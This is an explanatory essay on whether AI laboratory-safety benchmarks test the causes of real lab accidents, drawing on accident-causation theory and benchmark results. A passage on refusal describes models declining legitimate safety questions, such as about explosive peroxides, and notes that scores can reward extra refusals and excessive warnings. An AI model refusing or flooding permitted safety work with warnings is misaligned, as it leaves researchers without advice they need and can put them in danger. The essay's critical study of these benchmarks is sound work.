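# Do AI Knowledge Benchmarks Test What Causes Laboratory Accidents?

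## How accidents are investigated and how AI models are tested

Laboratory safety benchmarks are fixed sets of questions, with a scoring rule, that measure how much AI models know about working safely with chemicals, biological agents and equipment. Scientists now ask these models how to plan and run experiments, and a bad answer could get someone hurt. Benchmarks let researchers compare models before people rely on them. LabSafety Bench, for example, consists of written questions about hazards, protective equipment and rules.

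Accident investigators often find causes other than a lack of knowledge. For example, a student makes a far larger batch than usual and nobody reviews the plan. Nobody acts on a near miss, which is an event that could have caused injury or loss but did not. A supervisor is away, or experienced people hurry. If most laboratory accidents happen like this, a model could do very well on a safety test and still prevent few of them.

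### Immediate and underlying causes

The immediate cause of an accident is the physical event or act that set it off, such as a spark or a dropped syringe. An underlying cause is a condition that let the immediate cause occur or do harm, such as absent supervision. At Texas Tech University in 2010, an explosive compound detonated while a graduate student stirred it. The stirring was the immediate cause. One underlying cause was that no policy required students to consult someone before exceeding the laboratory's limit on how much to make, and about a hundred times that amount had been made.

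The Chemical Safety Board (CSB) is the US federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, and it has no enforcement powers. Its *Texas Tech University Laboratory Explosion* explains that investigators distinguish an accident's immediate cause from the deficiency behind it because fixing the immediate cause prevents only the identical accident, while fixing the deficiency prevents many similar ones. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) takes the same view in *Human factors in accident investigations*.

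The terms are less settled than the idea behind them. The HSE's workbook *Investigating accidents and incidents* first describes an underlying cause as a less obvious organisational reason, and on the next page as an unsafe act or condition, such as a removed guard. In *Confirmation of incident definitions immediate underlying and root causes*, NEBOSH, a British examining body for safety qualifications, adopted the second definition for its courses. It uses "immediate cause" for the blade or substance that caused the injury, and "root cause" for organisational failings. Anyone comparing reports from different countries has to check which sense the investigators meant.

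### Layers with holes in them

The CSB took its framework for finding underlying causes from James Reason, a psychologist at the University of Manchester. In *Human error*, Reason (2000) contrasts two ways of thinking about mistakes. The person approach attributes them to forgetfulness, carelessness or recklessness, and its remedies are retraining, discipline and more procedures. The system approach assumes that people will err even in the best organisations, and examines how and why the defences failed.

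Reason pictures those defences as slices of Swiss cheese, one behind another. Some defences are engineered, such as alarms and automatic shutdowns, while others depend on people or on procedures. Every slice has holes, which open, close and move. A hole in one slice usually does no harm because the next slice is solid at that point. An accident happens when holes in many slices line up for a moment and a hazard passes through.

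Holes in the defences come from active failures and latent conditions. Active failures are unsafe acts by people in direct contact with the work, and their effect is usually brief. Latent conditions come from decisions by designers, managers and procedure writers, and can lie dormant for years. They can make errors more likely, through time pressure, fatigue or inexperience, and can leave lasting weaknesses in the defences, such as alarms that people don't trust or procedures they can't follow. Active failures correspond roughly to immediate causes and latent conditions to underlying ones. Reason argues that the exact form of an active failure is hard to foresee, but that people can find and repair latent conditions before anything goes wrong.

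The model took about ten years and several versions to reach this form, with direct influence from the engineer John Wreathall, according to the history by Larouzee and Le Coze (2020), *Good and bad reasons*. The CSB adapted it to universities by naming six slices, whose contents the US Department of Energy's *Operating Experience Summary* (2014) spells out:

| Layer | What it contains |
|---|---|
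| Student or researcher | Knowledge, skills, actions and decisions |
| Principal investigator (PI), the researcher who leads the laboratory | Laboratory policies, practices, leadership and oversight |
| Department | Departmental policies, practices, leadership and oversight |
| University | University policies, practices, leadership and oversight |
| Funder | Grant rules and requirements that bear on the research |
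| Regulators and academic associations | Regulations and good-practice guidance |

Knowledge appears by name in only one of the diagram's six layers, alongside skills, actions and decisions. This is the first reason to suspect that a knowledge test covers only a small part of what causes accidents. The diagram can't confirm this because, as the CSB notes, it leaves out how much each hole matters and how reliable each layer is. In principle, one missing fact at the bench could matter more than every administrative failing above it.

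### Why protective equipment ranks last

The CDC's *Hierarchy of Controls*, a guidance page from the US public health agency, ranks five kinds of defence from generally most to least effective. Elimination removes the hazard, for instance by changing a process so that it no longer needs a toxic chemical. Substitution replaces the hazard with something safer. Engineering controls, such as ventilation and barriers, keep the hazard away from the worker. Administrative controls change how people work, through training, rest breaks or limits on who may enter. Personal protective equipment (PPE), such as gloves and safety glasses, comes last.

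The ranking is based on how much human action each control requires. The top three require little once they are in place. PPE protects only a person who picks the right item and wears it correctly every time. The CSB makes the same argument about Texas Tech, where students decided for themselves when to wear goggles and the injured student had taken his off. The CDC still requires PPE where other controls cannot reduce exposure to a safe level.

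A question about which gloves to wear with a given acid therefore tests knowledge of the weakest control. A model may answer it correctly and never suggest using less acid, or none. An AI assistant here means a model that answers a researcher's questions or monitors the work while a person carries it out. Its advice is at best an administrative control, because someone has to read it and act on it.

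### Drifting from a procedure and never having one

*Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) cites court reports on disasters including Bhopal, Zeebrugge and Chernobyl as evidence that pressure to be cost-effective had moved organisations steadily towards the accident. Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, thought this described most big accidents better than bad luck, which the image of holes lining up suggests. People use the freedom they have in any job to find ways of working that take less effort, while managers push for ways that cost less, and both pressures move the work towards the edge of what is safe. Layered defences hide this movement because breaching one layer has no visible effect as long as the others hold.

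This is procedural drift, a gradual departure from an agreed way of working that comes to seem normal. Scott Snook coined the related term "practical drift" after studying how US forces came to shoot down two of their own Black Hawk helicopters. ISHN's *Practical drift and writing safety rules* quotes its definition as the "slow, steady uncoupling of local practice from written procedures". Near misses can contribute to procedural drift. *Sailing Too Close to the Wind?*, a paper on patient safety, describes how staff report faulty equipment or skipped steps, no harm follows, and the poor practice becomes usual.

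Workers can drift from a procedure only if one exists. The Texas Tech laboratory had no written procedure for making explosive compounds, only a limit that its leaders had mentioned to some students. *A new approach for explosion accident prevention in chemical research laboratories*, an analysis of two university explosions, found that both laboratories lacked standard operating procedures (SOPs), written instructions for doing a particular task safely and consistently.

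If staff have drifted from a standard operating procedure (SOP), an AI assistant could in principle compare what they do with what the SOP requires, provided it can observe some of their work. Asking staff what the SOP requires would not reveal the drift, since they could probably recite it. If no SOP exists, the assistant would have to notice that it is missing and treat that as a reason to stop. This second ability is harder, though not impossible, to test with a question that has one correct answer.

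Rasmussen warns against reading too much into broken rules. Workers almost never follow instructions exactly, which is why "working to rule" is an effective form of strike. An investigator can therefore nearly always find somebody who broke a rule, whether or not the breach helped cause the accident.

### How a benchmark is built and scored

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024, all for language models (AI that reads and writes text). It breaks a benchmark into the phenomenon it is meant to measure, the task the model performs and the metric used to score it. In GSM8K, a well-known mathematics test, the phenomenon is multi-step reasoning, the task is solving school word problems, and the metric is the share of answers that exactly match the right number. In a laboratory safety test, the phenomenon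 is something like "understands laboratory safety", and the task is usually answering questions.

Multiple-choice questions offer the model a list of answers, one of them correct. A program compares the chosen letter with the key and reports the percentage right. With four options, random guessing gives a score of about 25%, so only scores above that level are meaningful. Open-ended questions require an answer in the model's own words, which a human or a second AI model grades against a reference answer. Bean and colleagues write that multiple choice is easy to score, but models can game it and it seldom resembles real use, while free text is more realistic but more expensive and harder to grade. At least part of the scoring relied on exact matching in 81% of the benchmarks. About 17% used an AI judge and 13% used human raters.

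Both formats also pose a problem for testing safety because they give the model hints that a student at the bench doesn't get. The model can infer from a test question that there is something to be careful about, and a list of options often includes the danger itself.

A test has construct validity if its scores measure what people take them to measure. Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl set out the idea in 1955 for psychological qualities, such as personality, that nobody can measure directly. Bean and colleagues list several ways to check it. A test has content validity if its tasks cover every important aspect of the phenomenon, predictive validity if its scores forecast later performance, and ecological validity if it resembles the setting that matters. Only 53.4% of the benchmarks they reviewed came with any evidence of construct validity, and fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks.

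Another check uses correlations. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) gives the example of two mathematics benchmarks. If scores on one track scores on the other no better than they track scores on a geography quiz, neither has shown that it measures mathematics in particular. Researchers formalise this with a latent factor model, which treats each benchmark score as a weighted sum of a few hidden abilities plus noise:

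score = w₁ × ability₁ + w₂ × ability₂ + … + noise

A laboratory safety benchmark could mostly measure general knowledge and test-taking skill, in which case it would rank models much as any other exam does. Even a benchmark without this flaw would measure only some distinct kind of safety knowledge. The claim that a high-scoring assistant makes laboratories safer is a prediction, so it needs evidence from laboratories or similar settings.

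### Four questions to put to an accident

Without such evidence, past accidents are a reasonable place to look. For each one it helps to ask:

1. **Did someone in the laboratory know the relevant fact?** If so, missing information was not the whole trouble, and a model that also knows the fact adds less than its score suggests.
2. **Would anyone have asked an assistant?** People ask when they feel unsure. The CSB observed that supervision at Texas Tech relied on students judging correctly when to seek out the PI. An assistant that waits for questions has the same weakness.
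3. **Could the assistant have noticed the danger unasked?** This depends on what reaches it: a typed question, a notebook, a camera feed. Rasmussen's remark about safety management applies: "No control system will perform better than its measuring channel."
4. **Would its warning have changed what was done?** A person in a hurry, or one who has done the same thing safely many times, may read a correct warning and carry on.

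The last three fit together in a rough formula:

P(accident averted) = [P(asked) × P(right answer if asked) + P(not asked) × P(danger noticed unasked)] × P(warning heeded)

Some invented numbers show why the distinction matters. Suppose researchers consult the assistant in one dangerous situation in ten, it answers correctly 90% of the time, it never gives unprompted warnings, and people heed half its warnings. It would avert 4.5% of accidents. Answering every question correctly would raise that to 5%. Training the same assistant to warn people about half the dangers they hadn't asked about would raise it to 27%. Written benchmarks mostly estimate the second term in the formula, and under favourable conditions, because a real question may omit the detail that makes the work dangerous. The formula leaves out harm the assistant causes, such as a wrong answer that reassures someone who would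 otherwise have stopped.

### What accident reports can and cannot establish

All four questions are easier to answer once the outcome is known, but hindsight bias can distort the answers. *How Metaphors of Organizational Accidents and Their Graphical Representations Can Guide*, a review of accident models, explains that after an event people judge it more predictable than they did before and have trouble imagining how else events might have gone. *Falls from Height in the Construction Industry* cites the safety researcher Sidney Dekker and a co-author, who find this bias in almost every accident report. It affects the third question most. Anyone who knows which flask exploded can picture an assistant warning about that flask, but the same assistant might have warned about forty others that week, and people would have learned to ignore it.

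Accident records are also selective. *Safety Practices and Perceptions Among Laboratory Employees at a Tertiary Care Hospital* reports that laboratories tend to document only serious mishaps and underreport near misses. When the CSB wrote its Texas Tech report, it had gathered preliminary information on 120 university incidents since 2001 and found no national reporting system. *A Methodology for Dynamic Assessment of Laboratory Safety by SEM-SD* gives a later count of more than 260 accidents in US chemical laboratories since 2001. Most of them had casualties, which probably reflects how accidents come to be recorded. The records omit laboratories that had no SOPs and no accidents, and occasions when a student asked a question and no accident followed. Without these cases, nobody can calculate how much absent supervision raises the risk. Nor can anyone calculate how often knowledge prevents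 harm, which may make knowledge look less important than it is.

Every cause has causes of its own, so an investigator has to stop somewhere. Rasmussen, in *Event analysis and the problem of causality*, calls this a pragmatic stop-rule. According to *Perspectives on Human Error*, the search usually ends at the person nearest the accident who could have acted differently. The CSB deliberately goes further, to funders and regulators, but investigators who start with six layers will look for a deficiency in each, and at Texas Tech the CSB found deficiencies in every layer of the university's safety management. Part of the contrast between what benchmarks test and what accident reports blame may therefore come from the investigators' method. The reports are more reliable on facts that predate the accident, such as whether a written procedure existed and who had heard of the limit, than on the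 share of blame they assign to each.

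## LabSafety Bench and other written tests

The main written test of laboratory safety for AI models is *LabSafety Bench* (2024), by Yujun Zhou, Xiangliang Zhang and colleagues, later published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. They built it because, in a survey of University of Notre Dame graduate students who often do experiments, more than 10% already used AI models regularly. The benchmark uses both formats described above, multiple-choice and open-ended, and the way it was built explains much about what its scores can measure.

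### From safety manuals to questions

Zhou and colleagues started with texts on working safely, including textbooks and material from the World Health Organization (WHO) and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates workplace safety in the US. Experts picked out "knowledge points", the individual facts and rules a laboratory worker should know. GPT-4o, a model OpenAI released in 2024, drafted questions from these points, and people checked the drafts.

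Suppose an expert marks the rule that you pour acid into water and never water into acid. GPT-4o turns it into a question about a student diluting concentrated sulfuric acid, with one right option and several tempting wrong ones. A human checker then makes sure that the right option is correct and that nobody could reasonably defend the others.

LabSafety Bench has 765 multiple-choice questions, of which 632 are text only and 133 come with an image. *LABSHIELD* (2026) takes the image format further.

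The team then used the questions to generate 404 short laboratory scenarios with 3,128 open-ended tasks. Each scenario has four hazard tasks (1,616 in total), which cover the most common hazards, improper operation, effects on the laboratory environment and the most likely incidents. In the other 1,512 tasks, the model has to predict the consequence of something a person might do in the scenario.

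This is a sensible way to build an exam. The correct answers come from recognised authorities, so disputes about them should be rare, and a model can draft questions much faster than experts can. One weakness is that the team also tested GPT-4o, which had drafted the questions. A model may have an advantage over other models on questions in its own style. Human checking catches wrong answers but wouldn't necessarily remove that advantage.

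### What follows from starting with manuals

Safety manuals are mostly organised by hazard, with separate chapters on flammable liquids and compressed gases, for example. Each chapter explains the right thing to do once you know it's the one you need. Accident reports instead follow events in order, describing what people planned, what they changed, who was in the room and what had gone slightly wrong the month before. In many of these accidents, the hard part was recognising that a particular chapter applied at all.

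A question written from a manual usually identifies the hazard already. One of the published LabSafety Bench scenarios begins with a technician mixing chemicals that release toxic gases, so the reader knows about the gas before reaching the question. A technician at the bench might know only the names on two bottles.

Writing questions from manuals also affects how many questions each topic gets. If a manual has forty pages on storing chemicals and one line on telling a supervisor about a change of plan, a question set made from it will probably have similar proportions unless someone corrects them. Those proportions may not match how often each problem contributes to an accident or how badly people get hurt.

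Manuals also cover organisational matters. OSHA's laboratory standard requires employers to have a written safety plan, the Chemical Hygiene Plan, which must specify which operations need prior approval. That rule applies directly to the kind of failure the CSB found at Texas Tech.

The natural way to turn the rule into a question with one correct answer is to ask which document lists the operations that need approval. A model that answers "the Chemical Hygiene Plan" gets the mark, but that answer isn't what a student with an oversized batch needs. The useful response is to ask whether the student's plan has been approved, by whom and for what quantity. The answers differ in every laboratory, so neither a national manual nor a fixed answer key can contain them.

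Accident reports would have their own problems of selection and hindsight. If a test included only explosions, a model could probably score well by always predicting one. Using both manuals and accident reports seems better to me than using either alone, because the manuals would supply reliable answers and the reports realistic situations.

### The first results

The scores are now mainly of historical interest, since newer models have overtaken GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and the others that Zhou and colleagues tested. The best model they tested answered 547 of the 632 text-only multiple-choice questions correctly (86.55%) and got 85 wrong. The percentage doesn't show how much those 85 errors matter, because a mistake about where to hang a lab coat lowers the score as much as a mistake about putting water on burning sodium.

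Open-ended hazard identification was harder, and no model scored above 70% on it overall. The models did best at naming common hazards, averaging 70.31%. They averaged 52.91% on improper operation, where they had to foresee what people might do wrong.

That gap of more than 17 points is probably the most interesting result for anyone concerned with accidents, because the models did worse on equipment misuse, which is often the immediate cause of an accident. The hazards of a substance are much the same wherever someone uses it, and thousands of safety data sheets list them. Fewer texts describe how people misuse equipment, which depends on the equipment, the task and the person.

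Even so, improper operation covers only what Reason called active failures. A model could score 100% on it and still fail to identify why a new student was running the equipment alone.

#### Longer answers

Answer length complicates comparisons of open-ended scores. Suppose a scenario has 30 plausible hazards and the reference answer contains six of them. A model that lists ten hazards at random will include two of the six on average and score 33%. If it lists 20, it will include four on average and score 67%, even though the longer list reflects no more knowledge. A grader can prevent this by deducting marks for irrelevant items, but that is hard to do fairly when the extra hazards are real but unlikely.

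In a laboratory, the longer list could easily be worse, because a researcher who gets 20 warnings about a routine procedure has to work out which two matter. An exam that rewards coverage gives developers a reason to build an assistant that gives so many warnings that people learn to ignore it.

#### Looking up the answer

Zhou and colleagues also tried retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a collection of documents and gives the model relevant passages along with the question. This standard remedy for factual errors did not help, and often made the answers worse.

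This result has at least two possible explanations. The search may have found the wrong passages, in which case a better search would fix the problem. Or the models may already have known most of the rules but had trouble applying them to a particular situation, so a page of general guidance only distracted them. The second explanation fits the gap between common hazards and improper operation, but the result isn't enough to establish it. Either way, a laboratory shouldn't assume that connecting an assistant to its safety manual will make the advice safer.

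#### Comparing models with people

GPT-4o outscored the people who took the same kind of written test. This is good evidence that it could recall more safety rules than they could, so someone looking up a rule might reasonably start with such a model.

However, this comparison covers only exam performance. In a laboratory, a person who has forgotten a rule can still read the label on a bottle, notice that a flask is too hot to touch or ask a colleague. People also know things about their own laboratory that the exam doesn't cover, such as which fume hood has a weak fan. The exam removes these advantages and relies on memory for text, which is where a language model is strongest. A fairer comparison would have people do realistic work with or without an AI assistant and count the dangers each group missed.

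### Heating ethanol and toluene

One published scenario involves heating ethanol and toluene. The question assumes that people use the equipment correctly and that no accident occurs, and the instructions given to GPT-4o for generating hazards contained the same assumption.

A good answer would cover the following hazards. Toluene and ethanol are both highly flammable. Toluene gives off enough vapour to ignite at about 4 °C and ethanol at about 13 °C, so both are dangerous even at room temperature. Heating them produces vapour faster. The vapours are heavier than air and can travel along a bench to a spark some distance away. Toluene vapour also causes dizziness and headaches, and hot glassware can burn skin. This information is correct and useful, particularly to a student who has never heated a solvent.

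The assumption makes sense as a way to write an exam. It separates the hazards of the materials from the endless list of things a careless person might do, and other tasks in the benchmark cover improper operation and likely incidents. But it also removes the circumstances that accident investigators spend most of their time on. Suppose someone added one detail at a time to the scenario:

| Added detail | Why it matters |
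|---|---|
| The student is using 5 litres, and the usual amount is 100 millilitres | A fire would be far larger, and the usual equipment may be unsuitable |
| Nobody else is in the building | Nobody can help, or raise the alarm if the student is hurt |
| The student has slept four hours | Forgetting to check the heat becomes more likely |
| The hot plate sparked last week and nobody reported it | There is a known source of ignition next to the vapour |
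| The supervisor has not seen the plan | Nobody experienced has had a chance to notice any of the above |

The liquids are equally flammable in every row. A list of material hazards that deserved full marks for the original scenario would deserve nearly full marks for all five versions, even if it didn't mention the new detail.

The first row shows how much a correct answer can leave out. Toluene vapour can burn once it makes up about 1.1% of the air. If 100 millilitres of toluene evaporated completely, it would form about 23 litres of vapour, enough to bring roughly 2 cubic metres of air to that level. Five litres could do the same to more than 100 cubic metres, about the volume of a laboratory six metres square with a three-metre ceiling. "Toluene is flammable" is true of both quantities, but only the larger one could fill the room with a burnable mixture. Ventilation and slow evaporation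 would normally keep the volume of flammable air much smaller.

### Scale-up, supervision and other missing circumstances

The published examples are too few to show how often LabSafety Bench covers scale-up, supervision, working alone, fatigue or near misses, so any finding about its coverage is based on those examples and on how the team built the test. The benchmark may have questions on these subjects. Safety manuals commonly warn against working alone, for example, and a question about that would easily fit the format.

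Some of these subjects suit written questions much better than others. A scenario can say in a few words that someone is working alone. To test scale-up, the scenario has to give both the usual quantity and the new one, and the model has to compare them without being prompted.

Near misses are harder still, because the relevant event happened earlier and may seem unrelated. A good test item would mention last week's spark among several harmless details, then ask about something else, such as how long to heat the solvents. The model would pass if it brought up the spark. A matching item without the spark would show whether the model warns about every hot plate.

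Fatigue and absent supervision are also hard to test because people seldom mention them in a chat. A tired student might ask about the temperature without saying that they slept only four hours. An assistant would have to ask to find out, but a benchmark that scores a single answer can't give credit for a good question. LabSafety Bench's hazard tasks are closer than its multiple-choice questions to testing whether a model notices danger, but in these tasks, too, the model is told at the start to identify hazards.

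### Scores of 2026 models

*LabOPBench* (2026), a test of laboratory decisions that uses images as well as text, gives some idea of how newer models perform. It includes 21 items on experiment safety, along with items on planning an experiment, monitoring it and handling experimental notes. There are two scores for each model in each category:

| Model | Planning (46 items) | Safety (21 items) | Monitoring (16 items) | Notes (14 items) |
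|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 50.4% / 49.6% | 42.9% / 50.8% | 43.8% / 41.7% | 61.9% / 65.5% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 49.3% / 48.6% | 42.9% / 44.4% | 44.8% / 40.6% | 65.5% / 71.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 54.7% / 54.7% | 33.3% / 40.5% | 44.8% / 47.9% | 85.7% / 86.9% |
| Grok 4.3 | 37.3% / 39.1% | 27.8% / 33.3% | 33.3% / 41.7% | 61.9% / 64.3% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 40.2% / 41.7% | 26.2% / 32.5% | 36.5% / 36.5% | 76.2% / 75.0% |
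| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 44.9% / 47.5% | 31.0% / 28.6% | 31.3% / 31.3% | 52.4% / 53.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41.7% / 43.1% | 29.4% / 27.0% | 32.3% / 35.4% | 64.3% / 64.3% |
| Intern-S1-Pro | 25.0% / 23.6% | 24.6% / 23.0% | 21.9% / 26.0% | 58.3% / 58.3% |

GPT-5.5 had the highest safety score, 50.8%. Claude Opus 4.7 scored about 86% on notes but no more than 40.5% on safety. Every model did worse on safety than on planning, except for GPT-5.5's second score, which was about a point higher for safety.

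With only 21 items, the ranking means little. If each item were scored right or wrong, a score near 50% would have a margin of error of about 21 points either way, larger than most of the gaps between these models. The consistent difference between safety and planning is more convincing, though it could partly reflect harder safety items.

The LabOPBench results suggest that the difficulty hasn't gone away as models have improved. These scores don't mean that GPT-5.5 knows less about safety than GPT-4o did, because the items are different. A 2026 model would probably do better than GPT-4o on the original multiple-choice questions. Several of the models in the table already have successors, so these figures will soon be out of date too.

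### When "safety" means refusing

Several benchmarks with similar names test whether a model refuses to help people do harm, for example by declining to explain how to make a nerve agent. This meaning of "safe" is common in AI research. These benchmarks don't test whether a model can help prevent accidents, where the person asking usually has a legitimate experiment and doesn't want to get hurt.

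*ChemSafetyBench* (2024) combines the two. Its introduction gives three examples of how a model could cause harm. In the first, the model wrongly assures a user that something is safe, and the user needs medical treatment after exposure. In the second, it wrongly confirms that a chemical is safe to transport, which could lead to an explosion. In the third, it gives detailed guidance that helps someone manufacture illegal drugs.

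The first two are accidents, and a more accurate model would help prevent them. In the drug case, accuracy is the problem, because a model that got the chemistry wrong would be less useful to the manufacturer. A developer could raise a combined score by making the model refuse more often, without reducing its false reassurances. Anyone using such a score to choose a laboratory assistant would need to see its parts separately.

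The benchmark has more than 30,000 samples, covering chemical properties, whether particular uses are legal and how to synthesise substances. A GPT model grades the responses. *A Survey on Large Language Model Benchmarks* (2025) calls it a pioneering work in chemical safety and likewise groups false information about molecules with instructions for making hazardous substances. That grouping is reasonable for listing everything that could go wrong, but less helpful for finding out whether an assistant would have stopped a particular accident.

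*SoSBench* (2025) is more clearly about misuse. It tests whether models comply with dangerous requests that take scientific knowledge to understand, in chemistry, biology, medicine, pharmacology, physics and psychology. It criticises some earlier work for concentrating on low-hazard tasks such as knowledge retrieval and classification. That criticism is fair for misuse, since a model can pass a quiz about toxins and still explain how to produce one. For accidents, though, even a simple factual question can be dangerous if the model answers it wrongly, as when a student asks whether two wastes can go in the same container.

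The contrast is even sharper with WMDP, an earlier multiple-choice test that SoSBench discusses. WMDP measures scientific knowledge that could contribute to hazardous applications, and researchers have used it to check whether they have removed such knowledge from a model, so a low score can be the goal. On LabSafety Bench, knowing more about dangerous substances counts in a model's favour, even though some of that knowledge could count against it on WMDP. Both ways of scoring can be valid because the tests have different purposes.

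*SafeSci* distinguishes safety knowledge from risk in a benchmark of 250,000 samples from several sciences. It favours objective scoring over graders' opinions, which should make results easier to reproduce. A companion set of 1.5 million samples is for training models to be safer. However, if developers train on material that closely resembles a test, higher scores on that test become weaker evidence of how models perform elsewhere, including in laboratories.

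Refusing too much can also endanger people in the lab. For example, a student might find an old bottle of diethyl ether with crystals around the cap. The crystals may be peroxides, which can explode if someone twists the cap. The right advice is to leave the bottle alone, keep others away and call the safety office. If a model refuses to discuss explosive peroxides to avoid helping a bomb-maker, the student won't get this advice and may try to open the bottle.

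Refusals would lower the figure in the earlier invented example. If the assistant that averted 4.5% of accidents refused 30% of the questions it would otherwise have answered correctly, it would avert about 3.2%. A refusal might make some people stop and think, which would offset part of this drop, but others would search the web or guess.

*onepot-Bench 0* (2026) separates refusal from competence more clearly than most benchmarks. It has three parts. SynthRefusal tests how models respond to requests involving harmless compounds, controlled substances and designer drugs. ChemAbacus tests basic chemical reasoning and arithmetic without tools. SynthBench tests whether models can predict the outcome of a reaction and choose a catalyst, using unpublished results from the developers' laboratory that models are unlikely to have seen in training.

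Across 13 models from six providers, refusal varied widely with the model, the type of compound and how much reasoning the model did. It also varied with how the request represented the molecule. A molecule is equally dangerous whether it is written as a name or as a string of symbols, so a model that treats the two differently is responding partly to the notation.

The leading models generally did well on basic questions about molecular properties and much worse on SynthBench. Hazard evaluation often depends on predicting a reaction's outcome, although testing that ability isn't a safety test in itself. Chemists choose a vessel, quantity and cooling method based on how violent they expect a reaction to be. A model that recalls the safety manual extremely well could still give poor advice if it predicts the wrong reaction.

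## LABSHIELD and other tests using images, robots and accident reports

Whoever writes a text question about a laboratory has already decided which details matter, but a person or robot at the bench has to pick them out of everything in view. Several tests from 2025 and 2026 come closer to real work by using pictures of benches, robots that check rules as they move, questions drawn from accident investigations, and requests for advice after a chemical release.

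### A robot's view of the bench

*LABSHIELD*, released in March 2026, has 164 tasks filmed by a robot's cameras at a workbench, a fume hood and a sink. A model gets four views of every scene, from cameras on the robot's head, torso and both wrists. Laboratory staff wrote the first tasks from OSHA's laboratory standard. Language models then generated more in the same style, and people chose the final set.

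The tasks have four levels of complexity: a single movement such as picking up a bottle, a short sequence, a long procedure, and work that takes the robot from one part of the laboratory to another. A separate scale covers danger and determines what the robot should do:

| Danger level | Situation | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A harmless task in normal surroundings | Carry it out |
| 1 | An acceptable task that needs care, such as handling glassware | Carry it out slowly |
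| 2 | An acceptable task, but something nearby is wrong, such as a chemical leak | Stop and alert someone |
| 3 | An instruction that breaks a safety rule, such as shaking an old bottle of picric acid, which can explode | Refuse and explain why |

The first half of the test consists of 1,439 multiple-choice questions about what is in the scene, what could happen and what to do next. In the second half, the model receives the pictures and an instruction, and must list the unsafe factors, name the hazards they create, choose a danger level and write a plan. This half is only partly open-ended because the model must choose the unsafe factors and hazards from fixed lists.

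One measure compares the model's list with an expert's:

overlap = items on both lists ÷ items on either list

Suppose the expert marks an uncapped bottle and an unknown chemical, while the model lists an uncapped bottle, clutter and fragile glass. Together they name four different hazards, and one is on both lists, so the overlap is 25%. Adding irrelevant hazards lowers this measure, so listing everything is a poor strategy. The overall safety score averages this measure with the others from the second half.

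| | Multiple choice | Safety score | Severe hazards underestimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 92.0% | 87.3% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 76.4% | 53.7% | 32.9% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 73.2% | 51.2% | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o | 73.2% | 41.7% | 28.6% |

Models' safety scores were on average 32.0 percentage points below their multiple-choice scores. The abstract gives this as "32.0%", but the fall is about 45% as a share of the average multiple-choice score. The gap is about 30 points without two small models that scored almost nothing on planning.

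The two halves measure different things, so some of the gap could come from harsher scoring. This doesn't seem to be the main reason, since people lost fewer than 5 points. But those people had training in the field and may have known which labels the experts preferred. For example, the list of hazards includes both "reagent spill risk" and "spill contamination hazards", and a model could lose marks by choosing the wrong one.

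GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet had identical multiple-choice scores, but their safety scores differed by almost 10 points. Anyone choosing between them on the multiple-choice scores alone would have missed this difference.

#### Underestimating severe hazards

A model underestimates a severe hazard when it gives a level 2 or level 3 task a lower level than the experts did. If the model rates a chemical leak as level 1, the robot keeps working slowly when it should stop. Rating a level 3 task as level 2 is less serious, because the robot still stops.

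GPT-5.2 underestimated about a third of the severe hazards, six times the human rate. GPT-5 mini, an older and smaller model, underestimated only 14.3% of them, so general ability doesn't fully explain the result.

The models also handled the two severe levels very differently. GPT-4o refused 88.1% of the level 3 instructions but stopped and raised the alarm in only 42.9% of the level 2 tasks. Claude 4 Sonnet's rates were 83.3% and 53.6%. A model can find the danger at level 3 by reading the instruction, but at level 2 the instruction is fine and the model has to notice what is wrong in the picture. Level 2 is therefore closer to the situation of a student following an ordinary protocol beside a leaking bottle. The percentages suggest that there were only 28 tasks at level 2 and 42 at level 3, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the gap is large for both models.

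Part of the problem is visual perception. Attention maps show that the models focused on solid, high-contrast objects and often neglected transparent ones, which include most laboratory glassware. GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet also did much worse when the team removed the safety rules from the prompt. The published scores therefore measure how models perform when the prompt reminds them about safety.

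#### Gaps in the reference answers

In one published example, the robot has to approach a bag of reagent in a fume hood that also contains a broken measuring cylinder and an unsealed hazardous chemical. The reference answer is to proceed slowly, because the task doesn't involve those hazards. A good colleague would also tell someone about the broken glass. The answers to two other published examples seem to have been swapped, so the robot may shake the picric acid but must refuse to take a cylinder off a rack. This may just be a mistake made in preparing the paper, but users should check the dataset.

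The fixed lists have no entry for quantity. One task is to weigh out 2 grams of sodium hydroxide and make 250 millilitres of solution. If the instruction said 200 grams, a model could describe the problem in its written analysis, but the lists would have no label for it.

The newest models in the results are GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude 4. The scores date from early 2026 and don't cover later models such as GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Fable 5.

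### Not seeing a hazard or not understanding it

A model may miss a spill because it fails to detect it or because it fails to identify it as a hazard. *Toward Autonomous Laboratory Safety Monitoring with Vision–Language Models* (Chakraborty, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) separated these two failures by giving models the same scene as a picture and as text.

The text was a scene graph, which lists the objects in a scene, their states and the relations between them, such as "gloves – on – clean surface". An object can also have a hazard label, such as "flammable", which describes the object itself rather than what is happening to it.

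Photographing real accidents in progress would be dangerous, so the team made artificial pictures:

1. GPT-5 turned the written scenarios from LabSafety Bench into scene graphs and marked each scene as hazardous or not. People checked the results.
2. An image generator drew five pictures from each graph.
3. Gemini 3 Pro compared the pictures with the graphs and rejected those that didn't match.

This left 1,207 pictures of 362 scenarios, 37.4% of them hazardous. A scene counted as hazardous only if something had already gone wrong, such as a spill or missing eye protection, so a flammable liquid in its proper place did not qualify.

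The main score is F1, which combines precision (the share of alarms that were correct) with recall (the share of hazardous scenes that the model caught):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

| Model | Picture only | Scene graph only, without hazard labels | Picture, with the model writing its own graph first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.85 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.68 | 0.93 | 0.78 |
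| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.62 | 0.94 | 0.70 |

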